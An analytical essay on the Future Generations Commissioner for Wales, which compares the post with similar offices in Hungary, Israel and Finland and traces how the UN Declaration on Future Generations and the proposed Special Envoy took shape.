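# The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales and the UN Declaration on Future Generations

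## The Welsh commissioner and the offices in Hungary, Israel and Finland

The Declaration on Future Generations is a set of principles and promises about people who do not yet exist, and is not legally binding. UN member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Wales had by then spent eight years trying something similar. Since 2016 it has had a Future Generations Commissioner, an official whose statutory job is to look after the interests of people not yet born. The commissioner's office says that the Welsh law inspired the Declaration. On the office's tenth anniversary, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) also credited Wales with inspiring the UN's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations. Whether Wales offers much of a model depends on what its commissioner can do and how that compares with three other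 offices: an ombudsman in Hungary, a parliamentary commission in Israel and a committee of MPs in Finland.

### The Welsh Act

The commissioner's post was created by the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (the Welsh Act). Most of the Act concerns the duties of bodies other than the commissioner. Each public body it covers, including the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and fire services, must set "well-being objectives" that maximise its contribution to seven national goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, to have cohesive communities, and to have a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language.

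In pursuing the goals, public bodies must follow the Act's sustainable development principle, which is to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. To do this, they must use five "ways of working". They have to balance short-term needs against long-term ones, act early to prevent problems, and check how each objective affects the other goals and the work of other bodies. They also have to collaborate, and to involve people who reflect the diversity of the area they serve. A council planning a new road would have to work through all five, but would still have to decide for itself whether to build the road.

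The Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, after consulting a committee of the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), and fund the office. Most of the commissioner's functions do not bind public bodies. The commissioner may advise them, encourage good practice and do research, and must publish a report before each Senedd election on how public bodies should improve.

The commissioner's strongest power is in section 20, which allows the commissioner to review whether a public body is taking account of the long-term effects of its actions. The commissioner may require the body to provide information, unless another law forbids it, and must publish the results of the review. If the commissioner makes recommendations, section 22 requires the body to take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to or it decides on an alternative. The body must publish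 a response, with reasons for any refusal.

Derek Walker, who succeeded the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, in 2023, has described this power with little enthusiasm. In evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), its review of the Act after ten years, he said that public bodies are "not required to deliver on those recommendations". That slightly understates section 22, since a body with neither a good reason nor an alternative plan would be in breach of it. But the body judges its own reasons, and the commissioner cannot overrule it.

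The future generations the commissioner speaks for are also easy to confuse with children and young people. Future generations do not exist yet, so strictly speaking nobody can report their views. Children and young people are alive now and can complain for themselves. In Wales they also have a Children's Commissioner, whom the Welsh Act names separately as a member of the panel that advises the future generations office. The Senedd committee blurred this distinction when it thanked the children in its focus groups for representing "the views and frustrations of future generations".

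### A call to pause data centres

A current dispute shows the limits of the commissioner's power. Wales had 154 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, more than any other part of Great Britain outside London (Senedd Research, *Data centres in Wales*, 2026). It also has two AI Growth Zones, areas the UK Government has chosen for AI infrastructure. In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards exist (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, 2026). CPRW, a countryside charity, soon backed the call. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) described the call more broadly, as one for a pause on all new data centres, AI or not, until their combined environmental impact has been assessed.

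The call was not legally binding. Councils could keep approving applications. Ministers did not have to reply, because the duty to respond in section 22 covers only recommendations from a section 20 review. Walker could try to get a formal answer by making the same demand in such a review, but ministers could then refuse and publish their reasons.

Earlier that month the Welsh Government "called in" an application for a huge data centre in the east of Cardiff, which meant that ministers would decide it instead of the council. Shipton (2026) reports in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* that they did so less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. In September ministers had also issued a holding direction over plans for a data centre on the Cardiff East Park and Ride site, as Molloy (2026) reported in *Data centre plans put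 on hold as ministers intervene*. A holding direction stops a council from granting permission while ministers decide whether to step in. Ministers can therefore freeze a particular scheme themselves, while the commissioner can ask them to freeze all of them and make it politically awkward to refuse, which is probably the point of a public call.

### Does the law lack teeth?

Many witnesses told the Senedd committee that the Act is hard to enforce. Wales Environment Link, Climate Cymru and the Pembrokeshire Coast National Park said nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales cited failed attempts to use it against new fast-food outlets. The commissioner's office does cite one partial success, in which a seaweed farm, Câr-y-Môr, relied on the Act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents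 the councils bound by the Act, complained that it contains no obvious tools for testing whether a policy advances the goals, and no consequences if it does not. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the committee who had scrutinised the original bill, warned of a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

The complaint is also about funding. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that an office with £1.6 million a year was trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The office's budget is about five pence for every £1,000 the public sector spends.

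The Act is a little more enforceable than critics suggest. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, argued that courts could review some of its duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties concern procedure, so a claimant who won would normally get the decision taken again, possibly with the same result.

The office's main reply is that Welsh legislators designed it this way. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, sorted Welsh commissioners into regulators, who enforce legal standards; champions, who defend the rights of a particular group; and promoters, who advise and encourage. The future generations commissioner is a promoter, the weakest of the three types. Walker told the committee that the Act works through "positive behaviours, innovation and shared responsibility" and that any reform should protect this approach. Some public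 bodies agreed, fearing that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with another kind of box-ticking. Howe said the threat of a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to get action.

But both commissioners have called for a stronger law. Howe asked for a power to go to court when a public body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. In *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter* (2026), his response to the committee's findings, Walker said that the Act must "be backed by the legal strength required to deliver real change". The government gave the firmest defence of the existing arrangement. Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, said that withholding legally enforceable rights from the public was an "intentional policy choice". The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and favoured modest change, saying that the next Welsh Government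 should consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges.

The office has made little use of its existing power to conduct section 20 reviews. By March 2026 commissioners had carried out two in ten years, both under Howe. Cost is one reason, and Walker said that a change in accounting rules had stopped the office from building up reserves to pay for reviews. The committee called this unacceptable. In July 2026 Walker nevertheless announced a section 20 review of how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

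Nobody has fully evaluated whether the Act and the commissioner have changed what happens in Wales. The Auditor General, who heads Audit Wales, concluded in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but not driving the system-wide change its makers intended. He found wide variation between and within organisations, with the health system lagging. Walker judged that Wales is not on track to meet the seven goals, although public bodies are getting better at applying the Act. The commissioner's office claims achievements in schools, transport, food and river pollution, but several witnesses, including Howe, conceded that it is hard to show that the Act caused any particular decision.

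The M4 relief road illustrates the problem. Howe argued publicly against the motorway scheme near Newport, and the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. Supporters of the Act often cite the case, but Drakeford gave both cost and environmental damage as reasons, and the cost alone might have been enough to stop the scheme.

The Welsh Government brought in a research fellow to design a proper study, but said that it could not commit the next government to carrying it out. When Walker recommended a formal review of the Act, the Welsh Government (2026) answered, "Considering positively for the future".

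### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary had a stronger office before Wales had one. In 2007 its parliament amended the law on ombudsmen to add a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, and in 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to the post. Fülöp based most of his work on the right to a healthy environment in the constitution of the time. This gave his office a legal right to cite when a public authority got things wrong, which the Welsh office lacks.

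The ombudsman could investigate complaints from citizens, demand documents, comment on bills and take part in court cases. Fülöp could also call on a polluter to stop, and could seek the suspension of an official decision if carrying it out threatened serious environmental damage. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), a survey of such institutions for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that observers rank the Hungarian and Israeli offices as the most ambitious of their kind in the breadth and depth of their mandates.

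Hungary's office lasted less than four years as a separate body. A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect in January 2012 and replaced several specialised ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Responsibility for future generations went to one of the new commissioner's deputies. The deputy can monitor, speak out, and propose that the commissioner open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court, but the commissioner decides whether to do so. The office clearly lost independence, but it was not quite abolished, since the Fundamental Law itself gave a deputy the task of defending the interests of future generations. Fülöp left during 2012 and others took on the role.

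### Israel's commission

Israel's office was part of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. In October 2000, Joseph Lapid introduced a private member's bill to create it, which the Knesset passed in March 2001 as an amendment to the law on its own proceedings. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee, became commissioner for a five-year term.

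The Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016) describes the procedure. The World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, put this account online after the office had closed. The Knesset's secretariat sent the commissioner every bill, and Shoham picked out those with "particular relevance for future generations". The law defined this across twelve fields, from natural resources to demography, plus anything the constitution committee added. Foreign and security policy were outside the mandate. The chair of the committee handling the bill had to invite the commissioner to its debates, and a summary of the commissioner's opinion went to the full chamber with the bill. The commissioner could also demand information from any body that the State Comptroller inspects, although a minister could withhold it on grounds of security, foreign relations or public safety.

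The commissioner's power to delay bills came from a single clause, section 34(e), which required committee chairs to agree the timing of a debate with the commissioner and allow "reasonable time" to collect data and prepare an opinion. The law included no veto. But Rose and Hoffmann read the clause as letting the commissioner decide how much time was reasonable, and for a bill tied to the budget timetable, a long enough delay can have the same effect as a veto. The commission's own account went further, describing "the means to prevent such legislation from taking place", which the text of the law supports only if delay counts as prevention.

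According to Rose and Hoffmann, Shoham avoided using the delay aggressively because the Knesset could change the law by a simple majority. With up to four staff and a budget of about €400,000 a year, the commission worked on 273 issues and started 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. That is a high rate for such a small office, but the count includes amendments to existing laws and doesn't show how many would have passed anyway.

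Shoham took future generations to mean everyone not yet born, starting with the baby who will be born tomorrow. He also agreed to speak up for today's children. Rose and Hoffmann think that this softened the apparent conflict between present and future people. It may have been politically useful, but it extended his job to people the office wasn't meant to represent.

Shoham and Kurre (2021), in *Institutions for a Sustainable Future*, date the commission's work from 2001 through 2006. A successor was supposed to follow when Shoham's term ended, but none did, and the Knesset formally abolished the post in 2010. FDSD, a British foundation for democracy and sustainable development, cites a Knesset researcher who attributed this to the commission's cost and to members' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member objected that an "external party" was deciding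 what was morally good or bad, and so doing the members' job for them.

### Finland's committee

That objection does not apply in Finland, where the guardians are members of parliament. The Finnish parliament set up its 17-member Committee for the Future in 1993, at first as a temporary body to respond to a government report on the country's long-term prospects, and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each electoral term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Between reports, the committee hears from experts, studies the effects of new technology and gives opinions to other committees.

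The committee cannot stop or delay a bill, or order a public body to do anything. But it has a secure place in parliament's routine and its members come from the political parties, so its ideas reach people who may later be ministers. Unlike the other offices here, it has no special duty to speak for the unborn as against the living. Walker wants Wales to have a similar committee. *Future generations don't have a vote*, by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, asked the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future on the model of Finland, Lithuania and others.

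### Do stronger powers shorten an office's life?

| Office | Legal basis | Strongest power over a decision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales: commissioner | Act of 2015 | Recommendations that a body must follow or answer with reasons | In place since 2016 |
| Hungary: ombudsman | 2007 amendment to the ombudsman law | Seeking suspension of environmentally harmful decisions | Separate office 2008–2011, deputy post from 2012 |
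| Israel: commission | 2001 amendment to the Knesset Law | Time to prepare an opinion, which could hold up a bill | Active 2001–2006, abolished 2010 |
| Finland: committee | Parliament's own committee structure | None | In place since 1993, permanent since 2000 |

The idea that strong offices do not last long is influential in Wales. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, used the Israeli case to warn the Senedd committee against making commissioners too powerful. Rose and Hoffmann likewise write that the Israeli office "ultimately fell victim to its own strength".

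The two offices in the table that could delay something are the two that lasted the shortest time, which fits the idea. But four cases prove very little. If powers and lifespans were unrelated, the two strong offices would still be the two shortest-lived one time in six.

The cases also vary in how well they support a link between an office's powers and its survival. Israel is the best evidence, because Knesset members complained about the commission's authority. But cost was a second reason for ending it, and Shoham hardly used the power that supposedly led to its end. Hungary is much weaker evidence. Its ombudsman lost independence in a constitutional overhaul that also affected other specialised ombudsmen, so it is hard to say that this one's powers were the cause. Finland's committee differs from the other offices in more than how much power it has. If Knesset members objected mainly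 to an outsider telling them what to do, the Finnish committee may have survived because its members are insiders, and giving it more power might not have hurt it.

The Welsh Language Commissioner is also a counterexample. The commissioner is a regulator who can set and enforce legal standards, which puts the post at the strong end of Brousseau-Navarro's scale. The post has existed since 2012, four years longer than the future generations post.

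## From Our Common Agenda to the adopted Declaration

National offices like the Welsh one can press only their own governments. Internationally, states had made promises to future generations for decades without giving anyone the job of following them up. By January 2023, at least 394 UN General Assembly resolutions had mentioned future generations, the first of them in 1961. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a declaration on the subject, accepting a responsibility to ensure that the "needs and interests" of present and future generations are "fully safeguarded". The phrase "needs and interests" became the central wording of the UN Declaration on Future Generations 27 years later.

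In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states promised to strengthen "global governance for the common future of present and coming generations". They asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to recommend how to do so.

### Our Common Agenda

Guterres replied with the United Nations' report *Our Common Agenda* (2021). It has proposals on vaccines, tax, the internet, outer space and measures of progress to complement GDP, and it calls for a Summit of the Future to agree on what to do. Only eight of its paragraphs, 52 to 59, are about future generations. In them, Guterres noted that almost 11 billion people were expected to be born later this century, mostly in Africa and Asia, and that earlier promises to them had not necessarily led to "meaningful steps".

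Our Common Agenda called for governments and the UN to get better at judging long-term effects, partly through impact assessments of major policies. It also called for someone to represent future generations, as committees or commissioners already did in some countries. For the UN, it suggested a Special Envoy for Future Generations and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence and has none left.

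Our Common Agenda raises the idea of a declaration last, in paragraph 59. The declaration would build on UNESCO's text, specify duties to future generations, and create a way to share good practice and monitor how governments handle long-term problems.

### The elements paper and the Group of 77

In June 2022 the president of the General Assembly asked two ambassadors, Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Satyendra Prasad of Fiji, to lead consultations as "co-facilitators". They had about three months, during which they held two meetings with states and one with outside groups, collected 75 written submissions, and produced an "elements paper" on what a declaration might contain. In their covering letter, Brandt and Prasad (2022) admitted they had "neither the time nor the space" to do the submissions justice.

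The paper defined future generations as those that do not yet exist and will "eventually inherit this planet". It also urged present generations to prevent developments, such as climate change, conflict and new technologies, that could threaten the survival of future ones. The draft included a long list of possible institutions, including regional guardians, ombudspersons and a "Stewardship Council".

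The Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for 134 developing countries, objected to much of this. In July the Group of 77 (2022) had argued that most future people will live in the Global South, so the South's priorities should form the basis of the declaration. It added that nobody could secure a sustainable future without tackling today's extreme poverty, hunger and debt. In September, after seeing the draft, the Group of 77 (2022) was "extremely disappointed". The draft didn't mention eradicating poverty or ending hunger. Its list of three existential threats did not reflect what the group had submitted, and terms such as "planetary well-being" had no agreed meaning. The group wanted to delete the whole section on new institutions because states had not authorised any of them.

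The July argument has some force. If most future people will be born in poorer countries, schools and hospitals built there now will serve many of them. But the interests of present and future people can still differ. A government can relieve poverty today by burning cheap coal, for example, but the grandchildren of the people it helps will live with the resulting warming.

### The 2023 policy brief

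Guterres denied any such conflict. In *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (United Nations, 2023), the policy brief detailing his proposals, he wrote that there is "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and taking future needs into account.

The brief dropped the plan for the Trusteeship Council, which had won little support from states, and proposed a standing forum instead. Guterres preferred a commission on future generations, set up as a new subsidiary body of the General Assembly. It would advise on putting the declaration into practice, receive assessments from the Special Envoy, and give national offices a place to share their experience, but it would make no binding decisions. Guterres warned that without a standing forum, the UN risked more "strong rhetoric not backed by any practical means of implementation".

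States discussed the brief at a series of meetings that spring. According to the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations Summary of Dialogues* (2023), which does not name the states, some asked whether the proposed institutions would duplicate existing ones. Another concern was that focusing on future generations would take resources from people alive now. The answer was that present generations should meet their own needs without harming later people's ability to enjoy their rights.

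That is a better answer than "no trade-off", because it allows for limits on how present people may develop, and limits can be expensive. In the adopted Declaration, states promise that the poorest will not bear "disproportionate costs" of cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, which implies that there are costs to share.

Fiji's ambassador had left by then, and Jamaica's ambassador, Brian Wallace, became co-facilitator in March 2023. The co-facilitators told delegations in a letter that they wanted a short text with periodic follow-up and no list of priority areas (United Nations, 2023). But many states wanted to put off negotiations until after a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The co-facilitators therefore settled for nine draft principles, which they published in the United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process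 for the Declaration on Future Generations*. Under one of them, states have a "duty" to keep sustainable development within the reach of future generations.

Cuba, speaking for the Group of 77 (2023), complained in July that important points from 2022 were still missing. It also asked how a separate declaration could fit with the General Assembly's decision that the summit would adopt only one document, the Pact for the Future. According to the page for the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, the Assembly responded by making the declaration an annex to the Pact, provided states could agree on it.

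### The 2024 drafts

The co-facilitators released the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* on 26 March 2024. It referred to "the rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity" and included a promise to "guarantee" their rights to the highest standard of health. The next draft, *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, changed the "rights" to thrive to an "ability", and *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*, from July, changed "ability" to "opportunity".

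Future generations' right to health stayed in the text longer. The July draft still included it as a "right of future generations", although states would now "protect" it instead of guaranteeing it. By August, the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* no longer stated who held the right to health, which states would protect to promote the well-being of "present and future generations".

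Later drafts also removed or softened other strong wording. The zero draft had warned that neglected risks would "compound harm to future generations" and that these risks were more foreseeable than before. Both statements were removed by the end of May. The July draft changed "obligations to future generations" to a "pledge" and dropped "future-proof". Some delegations had earlier asked the co-facilitators to explain that term and others like it, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2024).

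It is less clear who wanted the rights taken out. The legal analysis *Back to the Future?* reports that several authoritarian governments, backed by the Group of 77, pressed for language about sustainable development in place of human rights, while EU members and other Western states wanted more on human rights. This fits the group's 2022 position that ending poverty, not human rights, is the precondition for sustainable development. But that dispute was about human rights in general, and the drafts do not show who objected to giving rights to future people in particular. A Western government worried about climate lawsuits could have had its own reasons to object.

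Developing countries got much of what they had asked for in 2022. The July draft added a promise to leave "no one behind". The August draft added the right to development and a passage on the special challenges of African and other vulnerable countries. It also included "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states must act on climate change but richer ones should do more. Developing countries were less successful on money. They had wanted technology on cheap terms and an overhaul of the global financial system, but the Declaration offers technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and does not mention the financial system.

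### Broken silence and adoption

On 13 August the co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, which meant that it would pass unless somebody objected by the afternoon of 16 August. Several states did. *Broken Silence* (Surasky, 2024), a blog analysis of the talks, lists the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the Group of 77 among them, and counts objections to 11 of the 13 commitments. The post misidentifies one of the co-facilitators, so its list of objectors may also contain errors. The co-facilitators referred only to "some delegations and one group".

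The disputed paragraphs dealt with nuclear weapons, migration, how far rich and poor countries share responsibility for climate change, the meaning of "family", and the return of cultural property. As Surasky points out, the main obstacles were old disagreements that had little to do with future generations. States had the same arguments over the Pact, and would probably have had them over almost any UN text that summer.

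According to Surasky (2024), in *Declaration on Future Generations*, only two delegations still had objections by 9 September, covering four paragraphs. One objected to the wording on families and on peace, and the other to the wording on historical inequalities and on migration. Surasky thought consensus looked "distant", but delegations reached it in less than two weeks. The final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Its passage on families is longer and endorses "family-friendly and family-oriented policies", and its passage on migration is vaguer.

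States adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus on 22 September 2024. Consensus at the UN means that no state forces a vote on the text, not that every state supports it. Russia, with Belarus, Iran, Syria and a few others, had tried at the last minute to amend the Pact, arguing that many of its subjects were domestic matters, but failed.

### What the Declaration contains

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as all generations that "do not yet exist" but will one day inherit the planet. It opens with a preamble, followed by 10 guiding principles that states "will observe", 13 commitments that they "pledge" to keep, and 9 actions by which they will "implement, institutionalize and monitor" the commitments.

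The principles cover peace, human rights, development, solidarity between generations, the environment, technology, gender equality, disability, racism and international cooperation. The commitments cover most of the same subjects in more detail and add migration, education and health. The co-facilitators had wanted no list of priorities, but the Declaration contains a long one that includes physical education.

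The commitments open with strong verbs such as "ensure", "eliminate" and "protect", but set no targets or deadlines. The actions are mostly about method: using data and foresight, "promoting the use of" impact assessments, "encouraging" measures of progress beyond GDP, and coordinating across government. States "decide" only to hold a review meeting, and merely "take note" of the proposal for a Special Envoy.

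Only four of the 13 commitments mention future generations, and the rest could appear unchanged in a declaration about the present. Surasky similarly complained that the promises in the August draft would also benefit current generations and that none were specific to future ones. This makes it hard to sustain the fear that the Declaration puts future people ahead of today's poor, since if anything it gives future generations too little attention.

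In the 2023 policy brief, Guterres had suggested 16 elements for the declaration, lettered (a) to (p). They fared as follows.

| Suggested element | In the adopted Declaration? |
|---|---|
| (a) Gather existing commitments in one text | Partly. It cites the UN Charter and the Rio Declaration of 1992, among others, but not UNESCO's 1997 declaration |
| (b) Adapt them to a new era | In general terms |
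| (c) Recognise future people's needs, interests and freedom of choice | Needs and interests only |
| (d) Define future generations | Yes |
| (e) Recognise existential threats and catastrophic risks | No, only "challenges and risks" |
| (f) Recognise a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | No, states resolve to "act with responsibility" |
| (g) Meet present needs without compromising future ones | Yes, in other words |
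| (h) Consider future generations in decisions | Yes |
| (i) List the issues that affect them most | Broadly, through the commitments |
| (j) Set a common standard and practical mechanisms | Some mechanisms, no common standard |
| (k) Commit to humanity's continued existence | No |
| (l) Endorse a Special Envoy | No, the proposal is only noted |
| (m) Welcome UN work on foresight and impact assessments | Mostly |
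| (n) Welcome a regular global risks report | No |
| (o) Create a commission or forum, or hold regular meetings | No, one meeting only |
| (p) Review the results later | Yes |

The biggest gap in the Declaration concerns human survival. It includes none of elements (e), (k) and (n), which all dealt with threats to humanity as a whole. This is an odd omission, since there will be no future generations if humanity dies out. The closest the Declaration comes is a promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges". The three elements were already missing from the zero draft, so states did not remove them during the 2024 talks. The co-facilitators may have expected the Group of 77 to object to them, as it had to the list of existential threats in 2022.

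The standing forum disappeared more gradually. The zero draft offered an annual forum or high-level meeting as one option. In July the option became a meeting every five years, and in August a single meeting.

### Rights or "needs and interests"

A group of human rights experts had made the case for stronger wording in 2023, in the *Maastricht Principles*, published by the human rights organisation GI-ESCR. The Principles argue that no human rights instrument limits rights to the present, and that human rights belong to all members of the human family, including people not yet born. Surya Deva, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to development, also urged states to speak of future people's rights instead of their needs or interests. One practical attraction of this wording is that a right implies that somebody has a duty to respect it, whereas a government can weigh an interest against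 others and set it aside.

The argument from silence is fairly weak, though. Human rights treaties may have no time limit because their drafters never thought about people who do not yet exist, not because they decided to include them. Courts have also been cautious. In its 2024 *KlimaSeniorinnen* ruling against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights found that states have duties to act on climate change, without relying on any rights of future generations. *Back to the Future?* calls the loss of rights language regrettable but accepts that the Declaration's wording is consistent with current international law and with this ruling.

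There is also a philosophical difficulty, the non-identity problem. Big policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. Someone who would never have existed under a different climate policy can't easily complain that the actual policy violated their rights or went against their interests. Since the problem applies equally to rights and interests, it is a poor reason to prefer the Declaration's wording.

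Duties on the living can protect future people whether or not those people hold rights. This is a better defence of the weaker wording, but the Declaration avoids duties too. It drops both the "duty" in the 2023 principles and the "obligations" in the zero draft, leaving a "responsibility" that no one can enforce.

### What a non-binding declaration can do

No court can order a state to comply with the Declaration, and a state that ignores it does not have to give reasons, unlike a Welsh public body that rejects a recommendation from the commissioner. The Declaration can still matter, because campaigners, officials and judges can cite its agreed wording and later negotiators can build on it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was also non-binding in 1948, and it became the basis for binding treaties. Guterres's assessment of the years after UNESCO's 1997 declaration suggests that it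 is a less encouraging precedent.

In UNRIC's interview *The Declaration on Future Generations is an absolute novelty*, the Dutch co-facilitator said that the Declaration "motivates countries" to take future generations into account, and called this new for the UN. This somewhat overstates the novelty, since UNESCO's declaration and nearly 400 resolutions came earlier. World leaders' agreement to meet again and review what they have done is newer.

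Since 2024, Jamaica, the Netherlands and Kenya have hosted a series of dialogues on the Declaration. *One Year in Practice* (Arakkal, West and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of action around the world for the School of International Futures (SOIF), a non-profit that promotes long-term policymaking. Sophie Howe, the former Welsh commissioner, is a co-author. SOIF's *The Declaration on Future Generations from Principles to Reality* describes the organisation's work with officials, members of parliament and civil society in countries such as Kenya, Finland and New Zealand to build "interest, understanding and capability". This work is useful, but it comes from people who want the Declaration to succeed, and building interest is an early step. A law or budget that a government changed because of the Declaration would be better evidence.

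For the first official review, states asked the Secretary-General to report on the Declaration's implementation for discussion at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 83rd session. That session opens in September 2028 and runs for a year, so the meeting could take place as late as 2029, five years after adoption. The Declaration does not provide for any later reviews.

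## The proposed UN Special Envoy for Future Generations

In preparations for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 32 years before the Declaration, Malta proposed that the UN appoint a guardian to speak for future generations. The guardian would have attended international meetings, pointed out the long-term effects of states' plans and suggested alternatives, but would have had no power to make decisions. Malta had some standing on such questions because its ambassador had proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind in 1967, and in 1988 it had brought the protection of the climate for "present and future generations" to the General Assembly. States at Rio accepted a principle about the needs of future generations but did not accept the proposal for a guardian.

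Campaigners including the World Future Council and FDSD tried again before the 2012 follow-up summit, known as Rio+20. They wanted a UN high commissioner for future generations. The first draft of the summit's outcome, from January 2012, included a promise to "further consider" a high commissioner or ombudsperson. Negotiators removed this, and in the final text they only invited the Secretary-General to report on the needs of future generations.

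Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, published that report in 2013 as document A/68/322. It suggested appointing a high commissioner or envoy, making future generations a standing agenda item at the UN's new forum on sustainable development, and improving coordination between UN agencies. According to the UN's 2023 policy brief, only the proposal on coordination went forward. The brief does not explain why.

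Money and timing are probably part of the explanation. A high commissioner required a new post and a vote by states, while agencies could coordinate without either. States were also busy setting up the forum and starting work on the Sustainable Development Goals. But a standing agenda item would have cost almost nothing, so some states may not have wanted to give future generations a fixed place at the UN.

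### What the envoy would do

Guterres revived Ban's proposal in 2021 in Our Common Agenda, the United Nations report that began the process that led to the Declaration. He listed several bodies that some states and campaigners wanted, including an ombudsperson and a "Commission of Global Guardians for the Future". He proposed a Special Envoy "to help explore the viability of these and other options", so part of the envoy's job would have been to study whether the UN could create a stronger body. By 2023 he had dropped that task from the proposal.

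Under the original remit, the envoy could also represent people expected to be born "over the coming century". This group is narrower than the Declaration's future generations, which have no cut-off date.

In the 2023 policy brief, Guterres wrote that the envoy "would not be operational", meaning that the envoy would only advise and advocate, not run programmes. He listed five functions. To illustrate them, suppose that a poor coastal country plans to house 200,000 people on low-lying land, with technical help from a UN agency. The homes should last 80 years, but the sea will probably flood the site in 60. The plan would benefit people who need homes today, but many of those who would lose their homes to the flood have not been born.

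| Function in the 2023 brief | What the envoy could do about the housing | What the envoy could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Represent future generations' interests at the UN | Argue at UN meetings that the site is unsafe for later residents | Vote or force a debate |
| Advise on the future effects of policies | Publish an assessment of the flood risk up to 2100 | Demand the government's own surveys |
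| Help institutions for future generations share lessons | Put the housing ministry in touch with offices in other countries | Make the ministry take their advice |
| Help states plan for the long term, on request | Find experts and money for a better flood plan | Step in uninvited |
| Improve the UN's use of foresight | Urge the agency to check its housing projects against sea-level forecasts | Order the agency to withdraw |

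Guterres suggested that the envoy might also report to the General Assembly every year, and the envoy could use the report to name the scheme publicly. But the government would not have to reply. The Welsh commissioner cannot overrule anyone either, but can get a written answer after a section 20 review. The envoy would have to rely on persuasion and embarrassment. These would probably work better on the UN agency, which has a reputation for expertise to protect, than on a government whose voters are waiting for homes.

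Guterres claimed there was "ample evidence" that advocates for the future improve decisions. The only study he cited, by Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), was an experiment in which players of a game imagined themselves as the next generation before making a choice. This made them more likely to choose the sustainable option in some situations. The result gives policymakers a reason to try the exercise themselves, but it is weak evidence that listening to a UN official would have a similar effect.

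### From "I intend to appoint" to "take note"

In the 2023 brief, Guterres wrote that he intended to appoint an envoy and asked states to endorse the appointment. In paragraph 32(a) of the Declaration, states only "take note" of his proposal. The General Assembly confirmed in 2001 that taking note of something is neither approval nor disapproval. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a web page that tracks progress on the clause, describes it as supporting the creation of an envoy, which is more than states agreed to.

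The Secretary-General can still appoint the envoy, since Secretaries-General can appoint special envoys on their own authority and nothing in the Declaration forbids this one. But the General Assembly controls the UN's regular budget, and member states have only taken note of the post, which does not commit them to funding it. An envoy without their endorsement would also have less standing with diplomats.

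Paragraph 32(a) also narrows the role from the "voice for future generations" described in the 2023 brief to an envoy who would "support the implementation of this Declaration". Most of the Declaration's commitments do not mention future generations, so an envoy who kept strictly to that task could spend much of their time on the problems of people alive today.

### The announcement and the suspension

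Guterres moved quickly at first. In October 2024, about two weeks after states adopted the Declaration, his Under-Secretary-General for Policy, Guy Ryder, announced at a sustainability conference in Hamburg that Guterres would appoint an envoy. *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024), an article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cited the announcement as a sign that the UN was "moving fast" and discussed possible candidates, although there was no official shortlist.

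The UN was already short of money. Guterres had asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact for the Future in 2025, but states approved only $2.9 million in December 2024, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In March 2025 he launched UN80, the UN's reform and cost-cutting programme. That May, the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) still included his request for regular funding for an envoy's office. According to the same document, the UN had collected only 50.5 per cent of what states owed for the year by the end of April, the lowest share in seven years.

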